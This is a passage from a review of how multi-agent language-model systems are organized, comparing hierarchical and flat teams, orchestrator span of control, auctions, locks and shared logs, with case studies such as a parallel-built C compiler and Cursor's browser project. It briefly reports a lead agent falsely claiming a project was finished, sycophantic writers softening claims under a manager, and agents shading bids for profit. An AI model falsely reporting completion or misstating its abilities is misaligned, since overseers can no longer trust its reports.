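| Clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time | 210 s | 282 s |

The flat teams scored higher on utility (Cohen's d = 0.42, p = 0.009) and clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030). Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The hierarchical teams used 51.5 percent more tokens, and their reports contained 53 percent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could".

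The extra hedging in the hierarchical reports appeared during revision. Their first drafts matched the flat reports in hedging, length and variety of vocabulary, but in the 31 runs with a second draft, hedging rose by about 56 percent. The typical revision kept 88 percent of the previous draft, softened some claims and added about 30 words. Clarity was lower by an average of 0.14 points for each time the manager sent work back, or 0.07 points excluding three runs in which the manager asked for more revisions than the rules allowed. In the 11 runs where the manager rejected nothing, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, but the difference was not significant.

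Revision plausibly caused the loss of quality, as Agachan and colleagues conclude, but the judges scored only the finished reports. The first drafts matched the flat reports on measures of wording, but nobody checked whether they were better than the revisions that replaced them. The managers also chose which drafts to return. If they returned the weakest ones, reports with more revisions would score lower even if every revision helped.

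The design also leaves open whether the flat teams' problem was a lack of authority or a lack of revision. Their runs ended after the critic reviewed the draft, so the writer never revised it. Testing a third kind of team, whose writer could choose whether to revise after reading the critic's comments, would separate the two explanations.

The scores are uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the judges' agreement was between 0.08 and 0.17 for clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for utility. They agreed better about which report in a pair was more useful, and the utility result holds up when any one judge is left out, but the clarity result does not. Two people also compared 20 of the pairs without knowing which team had written which report. One preferred the flat report in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19, so the human check was inconclusive.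 All of these results come from one type of short report, and the differences are about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so the loss of quality is much less clear than the extra cost.

### Studies that disagree

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found large benefits from hierarchy. In their company-like system, executives plan the work, a drafter and a reviewer carry it out with a specialist's help if necessary, and a last layer prepares and checks the final answer. In the flat version, agents in nearly all the same roles discuss the question as peers. The table gives the flat team's scores first, then the hierarchical team's.

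| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, some unanswerable) | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |
| MuSiQue (questions that link several facts) | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |

The hierarchical teams also used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens than the flat ones. On SQuAD's unanswerable questions, they declined to answer 19 to 37 percent of the time, while the flat teams almost never did.

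These results are weaker evidence about authority than the laptop experiment, because the two systems differ in their whole procedure. The scores for SQuAD and MuSiQue measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer loses points. A separate stage for preparing the final answer could therefore account for some of the gain without correcting any reasoning.

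Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, got the opposite result. Their flat teams discussed each question for a few rounds and then voted. In their hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions, read the answers and made the final decision, which could overrule the majority. They report that the flat teams scored 5.26 points higher on average across four benchmarks on common sense, strategy, social situations and hate speech.

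The size of that advantage is doubtful because the study's figures conflict. Its table of accuracies implies an average gap of about 8 points. For the social questions, the gap is 9.5 points based on the table but 0.9 in the statistical test. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a weak leader is a particular liability when it can overrule a correct majority. Still, the flat team was ahead fairly consistently, in 15 of the table's 16 comparisons.

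### What a reviewer can check

Agachan and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because a manager helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only offer an opinion. Their experiment supports at most the claim about harm. The reports' technical specifications were easy to check against the product listings, but 85 of the 86 reports had all of them right, so a manager had almost nothing to correct.

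The other two studies rule out the simplest version of this explanation. All four benchmarks used by Muralidharan and colleagues have answer keys, and flat teams still did better. MuSR also has one, and flat teams did better on it with two of three models. But experimenters use the answer key to grade the work, and the reviewer never sees it.

Review tends to help more when the reviewer can check an answer more easily than it could produce one. Lu and colleagues found that verification brings larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking a completed Sudoku, for instance, takes far less work than solving the puzzle. Verification brings smaller gains on CommonsenseQA, one of the benchmarks on which flat teams did better, because checking an answer there takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

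| Task | Is checking easier than solving? | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Yes, the passage must support the answer | Hierarchical, with all three models |
| MuSiQue | Mostly, each fact is in a supplied paragraph | Hierarchical, with all three models |
| MuSR | Probably not, the clues need interpretation | Flat, with two of three models |
| CommonsenseQA | No | Flat, with all four models |
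| Laptop specifications | Yes | Neither, since almost all were right |
| Laptop strategy | No | Flat |

The pattern fits, but it is weak evidence. Except for CommonsenseQA, the entries in the middle column are interpretations of the tasks rather than measurements, and one could easily interpret MuSR differently after seeing the results. The studies also used different models and different kinds of hierarchy. A proper test would use the same team and task throughout, and vary only whether the manager rejects work on its own judgment or because a check has failed. Agachan and colleagues propose such an experiment.

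### How workers respond to authority

The expectation that authority would make the reports clearer came from organization theory, in particular from a simulation by Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, which first appeared online in 2022. Seven simulated agents repeatedly choose among seven options whose values they don't know. The best option is worth 1. An agent that picks an option worth v receives

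v[1 − χ(1 − F)]

where F is the share of the other agents that picked the same option, and χ is the importance of coordination, from 0 to 1. After each round, an agent updates its beliefs about the options from its own payoff, then mixes them with the average of its teammates' beliefs. In a flat team, every agent gives its own beliefs and its teammates' beliefs equal weight. In a hierarchical team, the leader influences the others but ignores their beliefs. It knows no more than they do and cannot reject their choices.

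When coordination matters, the hierarchical team generally earns the most over the first 50 rounds. Members of the flat team soon hold similar beliefs, but averaging leaves them with no strong preference for any option, so they keep switching. A leader with steady beliefs gives the others something to coordinate on.

The team can settle too early. Suppose χ is 0.5 and everyone has settled on an option worth 0.7. An agent that tries the best option alone receives only 0.5, so it looks worse than the current one. Over longer periods, agents that learn only from their own payoffs tend to overtake the hierarchical team.

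The theory assumes that followers respond to a leader by changing what they believe, and then act on the new belief. Language models appear not to do this. The writers in the laptop experiment kept their analysis and changed its tone, even though there were no consequences for ignoring the manager. Agachan and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, language models' tendency to go along with whoever is instructing them.

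The hedging also has a less damning explanation. In the simulation by Koçak and colleagues, an agent becomes less certain when it mixes in a different belief, then regains confidence from the payoffs of later rounds. The writers received criticism but no payoff, so they could not learn whether a change had improved the report. Some of their new caution may also have been justified, since counting hedging words does not separate evasion from honest uncertainty.

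On either explanation, a failed check is more useful to a subagent than an opinion. If the orchestrator tells the server's agent to make the data format more robust, the agent may add code and comments without finding anything wrong. If the orchestrator runs the app and the server together and a $20 item appears at $2,000, the agent learns of a bug it could not have found by looking only at its own half. An orchestrator that rejects only what fails a check also has fewer chances to spoil work that was already good.

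## How many subagents one orchestrator can direct

An orchestrator uses context and time on every subagent it directs, because it has to write briefs, read reports and check results. Organization theorists call the number of subordinates under one superior the span of control. Armies limited this number long before theorists studied it. In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton recommended three to six subordinates, with fewer near the top of the hierarchy.

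### Counting relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to explain the limit in 1933, in an essay that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). He thought that superiors underestimate their load because they count only their subordinates. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He deals with each of them alone, which makes two direct relationships. Each behaves differently when the other is present, which adds two group relationships. Tom also has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which adds two cross relationships. For n subordinates, the total is

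n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |

Adding a fifth subordinate increases the workforce by a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

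That limit comes from Graicunas's assumption that a superior can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. The formula only counts relationships and doesn't set a limit. Its totals depend on his decision to count each group once for every member. Counting each pair and each group only once gives totals of 21, 41 and 283 for four, five and eight subordinates, which still grow exponentially.

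A bigger problem is that the count includes every group that could form and weights them equally. Graicunas recognized that it overstates the load when subordinates' work does not overlap. For example, a British divisional commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar infantry brigades that did not regularly deal with one another.

When subagents communicate only with their orchestrator, the group relationships disappear. The orchestrator still has one relationship with each subagent, plus one for each pair whose work has to fit together. If 50 subagents each test a separate page of an application, the orchestrator has 50 relationships, compared with about 28 quadrillion under the formula. If all 50 write code that uses the same data, there are also 1,225 pairs to keep consistent. Defining a fixed data format in one document replaces those pairwise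 comparisons with 50 checks, one for each subagent's code.

### Reports, context and layers

An orchestrator's limit is easier to estimate than a manager's. If each subagent's reports total r tokens over the whole job, and the orchestrator has W tokens of context for them, it can keep track of about W/r subagents.

Suppose the orchestrator has a context window of 200,000 tokens and needs 80,000 of them for the task, its plan and its own reasoning. That leaves 120,000 for reports. If each subagent sends ten reports of 600 tokens, its reports take up 6,000 tokens, so the orchestrator has room for reports from 20 subagents.

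An orchestrator can direct more workers by putting coordinators between itself and them. Twenty coordinators can direct 400 workers if each has 20. Each coordinator reads 120,000 tokens of reports and sends 6,000 tokens to the orchestrator, so it has to leave out 95 percent of what it reads.

| Layers below the orchestrator | Workers | Tokens per worker that reach the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6,000 |
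| 2 | 400 | 300 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 15 |

The orchestrator could direct 400 workers itself by limiting each one to 300 tokens, so the coordinators do not give it any more information per worker. They help because each coordinator reads the full reports of its 20 workers together and can settle problems within the group. A coordinator in charge of both the app and the server would have a good chance of noticing that one uses dollars and the other cents.

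If the app and the server belong to different groups, that fact must pass from one worker to its coordinator, then to the orchestrator, the other coordinator and the other worker. With the 80 percent chance of surviving each handoff assumed earlier, it gets through all four handoffs 41 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the two handoffs within one group. A designer who adds a layer should therefore put workers who need information from each other in the same group.

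The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that such losses limit the size of firms. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) presents the simplest version of the model, in which every superior has the same span and each layer of management loses the same fraction of the output. If each layer preserves 80 percent, 400 workers under two layers produce as much as 256 would without the loss. Output per worker falls as the firm adds layers, but wages do not, so growth eventually stops being profitable.

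Williamson took the size of the loss as given. The evidence that it exists came from psychological experiments in which people passed a story or a drawing along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts one case in which a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after 18 people redrew it. People in these chains often believed they had passed on everything important.

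A wider span reduces the number of layers but leaves less attention for each subordinate, so the best span depends on whether extra layers or divided attention does more harm. Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, weighed wages against the losses from slow decisions and found that spans should generally widen toward the bottom, much as Hamilton had advised. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, also expect the best span for AI agents to vary, depending on the task, the agents' reliability and the relative importance of cost.

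### Full detail for one subagent at a time

The estimate W/r assumes that the orchestrator keeps every report in its context. Patel (2026), in *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, tested an orchestrator that normally holds only a status entry of at most 200 tokens for each subagent. When a subagent asks a question, the system loads that subagent's full task, history and current output, while the others stay as status entries. After answering, the orchestrator goes back to holding only status entries. Patel compared this with an orchestrator that had every subagent's full details in context for every question.

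| Subagents | Correct answers, one in full | Correct answers, all in full | Context, one in full | Context, all in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.7% | 60.0% | 561 tokens | 1,191 tokens |
| 5 | 96.7% | 38.7% | 633 tokens | 1,720 tokens |
| 10 | 90.0% | 21.0% | 816 tokens | 2,883 tokens |

Even the largest of these contexts filled less than 2 percent of the model's window, so the errors must have come from confusion between tasks rather than a lack of space. Accuracy of 21 percent is surprisingly low for a prompt of a few pages. Patel tried only these two ways of arranging the information, and a clearer layout of the full details might have closed part of the gap.

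The subagents in those tests were scripts that asked prepared questions. When Patel replaced them with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the selective orchestrator was right 80 percent of the time with three subagents and 84 percent with five. The orchestrator with all the details was right 63 percent of the time with either number. The selective orchestrator's advantage was still substantial, but this time the other orchestrator did not get worse as the team grew. Patel did not repeat the ten-subagent test with real agents.

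In the example above, using 6,000 tokens for one subagent and a 200-token status entry for each of the others would allow 571 subagents instead of 20. Time then becomes the limit, because the orchestrator deals with one question at a time. If each answer takes 10 seconds, it can keep up with 571 subagents only if each asks at most one question about every 95 minutes.

The method also makes it harder to notice conflicts between subagents. Suppose the app's agent asks how to display prices. The orchestrator loads everything about the app, along with a one-line note that the server is three-fifths finished. It does not load the server's details, including the fact that the server stores prices in cents. Patel did test five subagents whose work depended on one another, and the selective orchestrator still won by 94 to 57 percent. But the scoring looked for keywords specific to the asking agent's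 own decision, which does not directly test whether two agents' choices match.

### Choosing subagents from a directory

An orchestrator may direct only a few subagents but have thousands to choose from. Each can have an "agent card", a standard description of what it does, and the simplest approach is to put every card in the orchestrator's prompt. Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, found that this prompt grew from 771 tokens with 10 agents to 63,645 with 1,000. When a keyword search first selected up to 10 candidates, the prompt for 1,000 agents had only 767 tokens. The cost of each choice fell by 98.8 percent, and the time fell from 2.6 to 0.8 seconds.

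With 1,000 cards, the full list made the choices only slightly worse. The orchestrator, GPT-4o mini, picked the intended agent 97.6 percent of the time from the full list and 100 percent of the time from the shortlist. A further test used text passages in place of agent cards. With 5,000 passages, the full-list prompt reached about 448,000 tokens and every call failed, while the two search methods led to a correct choice 88.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. A current model with a million-token window could read the whole list, but it would have to process 5,000 descriptions to use one.

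The search can cause errors, because the orchestrator cannot choose an agent that the search missed. With 100 passages, the full list led to the right choice every time and the shortlist 98 percent of the time. The new search method did no better than BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords, so a developer can get the saving with ordinary search software.

### The orchestrator's ability and the subagents'

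A more capable orchestrator might manage a larger or weaker team. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators of the same pool of subagent models. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer the tasks themselves. They had to divide the work, choose a model and a role for each subagent, and combine the results. Average scores across eight kinds of task ranged from 25 for Qwen3-30B to 50 for GPT-5.4.

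Some of that difference probably reflects ability at the task rather than at managing. In mathematics, the models in the subagent pool scored between 10 and 32 alone, while the teams scored between 44 and 83. An orchestrator that breaks a hard problem into the right steps has already solved part of it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model the study tested in both roles, averaged 24 alone and 33 as an orchestrator, although it did worse as an orchestrator than alone at downloading batches of files.

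Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well orchestrators divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining results received the lowest grades. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number, because the time saved depends on how much waiting and repeated work the plan avoids.

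Since every orchestrator had the same pool of subagents, *SwarmBench* cannot show whether the orchestrator's ability matters more than the subagents'. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, using Qwen3 models of different sizes on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools. The orchestrator had 8 billion parameters.

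| Size of subagents | Orchestrator answers directly | Orchestrator reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

Once the orchestrator reasoned before acting, the size of the subagents hardly mattered. The subagents had fairly simple jobs, such as running a search or a piece of code. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator, not the subagents, limits such systems. The benefit came from letting the orchestrator reason, and making it larger did not help much. With reasoning switched on for every agent, a 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored between 21 and 24 percent, about the same as the small one.

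In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failures by hand in four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They also found that the orchestrator was the weak point, attributing 67.7 percent of the failures to it and 32.3 percent to the subagents. The orchestrator takes part in every task and has a chance to correct every subagent, so it is probably blamed for some problems that began elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that recovering from subagents' errors puts extra pressure on it.

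However, they found that more reasoning made the orchestrator less accurate. GPT-5 got 25.1 percent of orchestration steps right with its reasoning set to high and 30.2 percent with it set to low, while using about 69 percent fewer tokens at the low setting. They think that long reasoning crowds out the subagents' reports. The Qwen3 results may differ because the orchestrator there read a compact record of earlier steps, whereas this one accumulated the full outputs of its subagents. The models and tasks also differed, so the explanation needs a test that changes only the length of the record.

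In a web-browsing test by Kim and colleagues, weak orchestrators with strong subagents beat strong orchestrators with weak subagents, which is another reason not to generalize. A designer deciding where to place one strong model should first find out whether jobs fail because the plans are bad or because good plans are carried out badly.

### From 10 to 80 agents on one codebase

In the game-building experiment described earlier, Anthropic varied the team size from 10 to 80 agents. The share of changes that the older models merged fell steeply as teams grew, so their trouble with merging was partly due to team size.

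To see how closely the agents worked together, Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. An agent scores zero if it never touched a file that another agent had worked on. Scores stayed low with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, whose agents kept to their own files. In Graicunas's terms, these agents removed most of the cross relationships. Sonnet 5 did not need this separation, so the limit on team size depends on the model as well as on how the work divides.

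The experiment also compared three prompts for organizing the agents. One told them to form teams and work together, another prescribed the types of team, and the third named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. This is weak evidence against orchestrators in general, since the agents shared a forum and code repository under all three prompts, and the CEO of the largest team had 79 direct subordinates. A fairer test of hierarchy at that size would include a layer between the CEO and the other agents.

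Merging more changes didn't produce a good game either. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for people to play. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and says the models need a lot of human direction.

### Groups of hundreds

The claim that performance keeps rising with the number of agents comes from *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), which introduced MacNet, a system that arranges agents running on GPT-3.5 in a network without loops. An agent at each node produces a piece of work, and an agent on each link criticizes it and gives instructions for the next version. Agents pass on the finished work but not the discussion behind it. In a fully connected network, this makes the last agent's context grow in proportion to the number of nodes rather than the square of that number.

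MacNet ran with more than a thousand agents, and its performance followed a logistic curve as agents were added, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The number of agents is less impressive than it sounds, because MacNet assigns one to every link as well as every node. A fully connected network of 50 nodes has 1,225 links, which makes 1,275 agents. Small networks did not always beat a single agent. On a set of short programming problems, one agent reasoning step by step scored 0.61, and the best of six MacNet designs scored 0.55.

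*Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes later research on scale as mixed. More calls to a model can make results worse after a certain point, and researchers have begun to look for the Ringelmann effect, in which each member of a group contributes less as the group grows. The drop that Liu and colleagues found with 50 agents, and the peak at an intermediate number in tests of one to seven agents, fit this mixed record better than a steady rise in performance.

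Developers have nevertheless kept building larger systems. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents, and its successor K2.6 can use up to 300. These figures are upper limits, and do not show that the hundredth subagent improves results enough to justify the tokens it uses. In *SwarmBench*, which used its own framework rather than Moonshot's, K2.5 came ninth out of ten orchestrators overall, but second at tracing the causes of software faults and at a treasure hunt, two of the three tasks chosen to test delegation.

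## How agents coordinate without an orchestrator

Without an orchestrator, agents still have to decide who does what and find out what the others have learned. Most mechanisms for this predate language models. They include auctions, shared records, locks and fixed turns, and each replaces only part of what an orchestrator does.

### Bidding for tasks

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes an auction for networks of computers in which no machine has enough information to solve the whole problem. A machine with a task to assign becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement that includes a brief description of the task, the eligibility requirements, what a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle machines rank the announcements they have received and bid on a task they are suited to. The manager then ranks the bids and awards the contract.

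Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. The managers can process signals but have no sensors, so each needs sensors of several types spread across its area. Distance makes communication harder, so each sensor bids to the nearest manager it has heard from, and each manager picks a suitable set from its bidders. No machine needs a map of the whole network. A contractor can also split its task and auction the parts, so a hierarchy forms around each job, but no machine is permanently at the top.

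The sensors' bids stated facts, such as a position and a sensor type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for language models in which a bid gives the agent's estimated completion time, its confidence and the resources it needs. An agent can be wrong about all three, and an overconfident one will win tasks it does badly. According to *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), existing protocols do not adequately separate the abilities an agent claims from those somebody has verified.

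*Agora* (2026) bases its bids on the agent's price, speed and calibrated confidence, meaning confidence adjusted to match how often the agent is right. This takes one extra query for each pairing of a task with an eligible agent, so 20 tasks and 10 eligible agents need 200 queries before any work starts. Agents that keep their earnings have a further reason to misstate their bids. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Cohen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that such agents learned to shade their bids to protect a profit margin, though the market still completed most tasks at low cost.

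An auction assigns tasks but does not pass on what the bidders know. The app's agent and the server's agent could each win the half of the work that suits it and still use different units for prices.

### Blackboards and forums

Agents can share what they know through a blackboard, as the teams in the laptop experiment did. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) cite Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system described in 1980, as an early example. They point out that recent blackboards for language models still use a control agent to choose which agent acts next or which request to post.

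Without an orchestrator, the work can continue after one agent fails, whereas an orchestrator's failure stops everything. But something else has to end the work. Anthropic suggests a time limit, a limit on consecutive cycles without a new finding, or an agent that decides when the store contains a good enough answer. The last option gives one agent some of an orchestrator's authority.

A forum also lets agents talk to each other, so they can propose a common procedure or dispute a finding. Anthropic thinks this could prevent some clashes, depending on the agents' prompts and how readily the model collaborates. But the hidden-profile tests showed that a group discussion can settle on what everybody already knows.

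### Locks and turns

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a file or task until the agent releases it. If that agent crashes or fails to release the lock, other agents that need the file have to wait. Optimistic concurrency control instead lets all agents read and work freely, but rejects a change if the file has changed since the agent last read it. No agent has to wait, but an agent whose change is rejected has to redo some work. Both methods prevent agents from accidentally overwriting each other, but they don't prevent agents from deliberately making conflicting changes. For example, the agent working on the server could set the price format to cents, and the agent working on the app could change it to dollars an hour later.

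Agents can also take turns in a fixed order, each reading the finished work of those before it. If the server's agent goes first, the app's agent can see in the code that prices are in cents. But the server's agent still has to choose a format before it learns that users have poor connections. Taking turns is also slow, since ten agents that each need five minutes take 50 minutes in sequence and five in parallel. The tenth agent also has nine earlier outputs to read.

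### A compiler and a browser

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no orchestrator. To claim a task, an agent put a text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and removed its text file. A new session then started with an empty context.

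The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families, and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its output is less efficient than GCC's even when all of GCC's optimizations are turned off. By the end, new features often broke old ones. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, who compared the compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate team might produce.

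Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had the opposite experience when it tried to build a web browser. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that the company began with agents of equal status, which used a shared file to see what the others were doing and locked it to claim a task. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's fuller account the next month, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the figure at one to three. Optimistic concurrency control reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

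Cursor then separated planning from coding. In the final design, a root planner divides the project and hands large areas to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker carries out a single task on its own copy of the code, never communicates with other workers, and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Hundreds of agents worked this way for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, peaking at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour.

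Some of Cursor's earlier centralized designs also failed. In one, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and reported that the project was finished when it was not. In another, hundreds of workers had to queue for an integrator that checked and merged every change. Lin removed the integrator and let workers merge their own changes, so the final system divides the work hierarchically but combines the results without a hierarchy.

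Equal agents succeeded at Carlini's project and failed at Cursor's partly because of how the locks worked. Each of Carlini's locks covered one task, so a forgotten lock would block only that task, whereas Cursor's agents all had to wait for one lock on the list of all tasks. But Cursor's agents stayed cautious after the locks were gone, so the difference must have another cause as well. It can't be team size, since Carlini used 16 agents and Cursor used 20.

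The tests are a more likely explanation. Compiler test suites contain hundreds of separate cases, so each agent could pick a failing one and know when it had succeeded. Lin mentions no comparable measure for the browser in either account, and early instructions to implement web standards led agents to pursue obscure features in depth. Carlini also did some of an orchestrator's work himself by building the tests and giving some agents special roles. One removed duplicate code, another made the compiler faster, and another criticized the overall design and restructured the code. Cursor's agents, when they had equal status, had avoided this kind of responsibility for the whole project.

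Carlini's agents also got stuck once the tests no longer divided the work among them. Building the Linux kernel is one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault involved the files the new compiler had compiled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

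The two projects therefore agree more than they first appear to, since equal agents did well when the work came in separate pieces and badly when they shared one problem. This is an interpretation, because Carlini did not test planners and workers on the compiler, and the two projects used different models.

Planners in a hierarchy still need to coordinate with each other. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published by Lin in July, describes a test in which agents rebuilt the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. With Grok 4.5, the earlier planner-and-worker system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours. Planners unaware of each other had solved the same problems separately, and the code contained three SQL packages. An improved system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

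Several of the improvements resemble the mechanisms peers use. Planners record decisions in shared design documents, and all agents maintain a folder of notes for their successors. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts but, unlike the old integrator, does not have to approve every change. Cursor introduced these changes at the same time as a new version-control system and more review, so the test does not show which change mattered most.

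### A task queue in place of a main agent

Mao and colleagues built DeLM, a system that replaces the orchestrator with a task queue and a shared log. Each agent has its own copy of the work and claims tasks from the queue. The first agent to claim a task gets it, and an agent can hold only one unfinished task at a time. When an agent learns something useful, it adds a short entry to the log, marked as a fact or a failed approach, and can attach files for others to import. Agents can't edit old entries, so they post corrections as new ones. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the results below are from a later version that uses models released in September.

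The main experiments used ten long tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three runs per task. The baselines were the coding tools Codex and Claude Code, with and without their own subagents, and AOrchestra, a research system with a central orchestrator. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with the average time and cost per task. In the table, the single agent is Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Opus 5.5.

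| System | GPT-6 Astra: success | Minutes | Cost | Opus 5.5: success | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.7% | 27 | $9.01 | 81.7% | 131 | $20.31 |
| Main agent with subagents | 71.7% | 20 | $25.80 | 80.0% | 139 | $30.88 |
| AOrchestra | 70.0% | 26 | $11.94 | 76.7% | 157 | $24.22 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 17 | $13.65 | 93.3% | 65 | $17.91 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 13 | $23.90 | 89.2% | 53 | $29.98 |

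On the other benchmark, DeepSWE, two DeLM agents succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 90.0 percent for the best rival. With Opus 5.5, the figures were 88.3 and 73.3 percent. These gaps of 8.3 and 15 points are larger than the gaps Kim and colleagues found between orchestrated and peer-to-peer systems, which were five points or less.

Most of the gain in speed comes from less waiting. On one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73 percent of its time waiting for its subagents. DeLM's four agents spent 2 percent of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster. When Mao and colleagues removed any one of DeLM's features, two agents were only about as fast as a single agent. Hiding each agent's activity from the other slowed the system most, because the agents then claimed overlapping work.

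The same test leaves doubt about what caused the gain in accuracy. Removing a feature lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points, while DeLM's lead over the best rival was 12 to 13 points. Most of the lead remained even when the agents had no shared log and could only send each other messages. Part of the lead may come from the prompts. DeLM's agents received several pages of instructions on dividing work, checking results and deciding when to submit, while the coding tools' main agents got one added sentence telling them to use subagents. A fairer comparison would use an orchestrator with instructions of similar length and quality.

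Some of the rivals' failures also had little to do with hierarchy. On DeepSWE, Claude Code with subagents succeeded only 50 percent of the time. Most of its failed runs ended without a patch or ran out of time, often because the main agent was waiting for subagents that a ten-minute idle limit had shut down. The sample was also small, with ten tasks per benchmark. On Terminal-Bench with GPT-6 Astra, the standard deviation between DeLM's runs was about 13 points, as large as its lead.

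DeLM retains a little central structure. The first agent to start reserves part of the job for itself and posts tasks for the others, and the software enforces claims and tracks which agents are still running. After that, no agent has authority over the rest. Each agent assembles and submits its own complete solution, so the agents never have to agree on a final product. With four agents, accuracy on Terminal-Bench fell by 3 to 4 points. Mao and colleagues think this happened because each solution contained more parts built by other agents.

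### Choosing a role after seeing earlier work

Dochkina (March 2026) reports in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that agents taking turns did better than agents under a coordinator. The tasks were synthetic business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. In the pilot, eight agents running on GPT-4.1 mini worked under four procedures. A language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

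| Procedure | How agents get their roles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent reads all earlier outputs, then picks a role or drops out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce their intentions, then all decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents decide at once, using a record of roles in past tasks | 0.503 |

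In a larger test with 16 agents, the sequential procedure scored 0.875 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 percent higher than the coordinator's 0.767. Its advantage was about 12 percent with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

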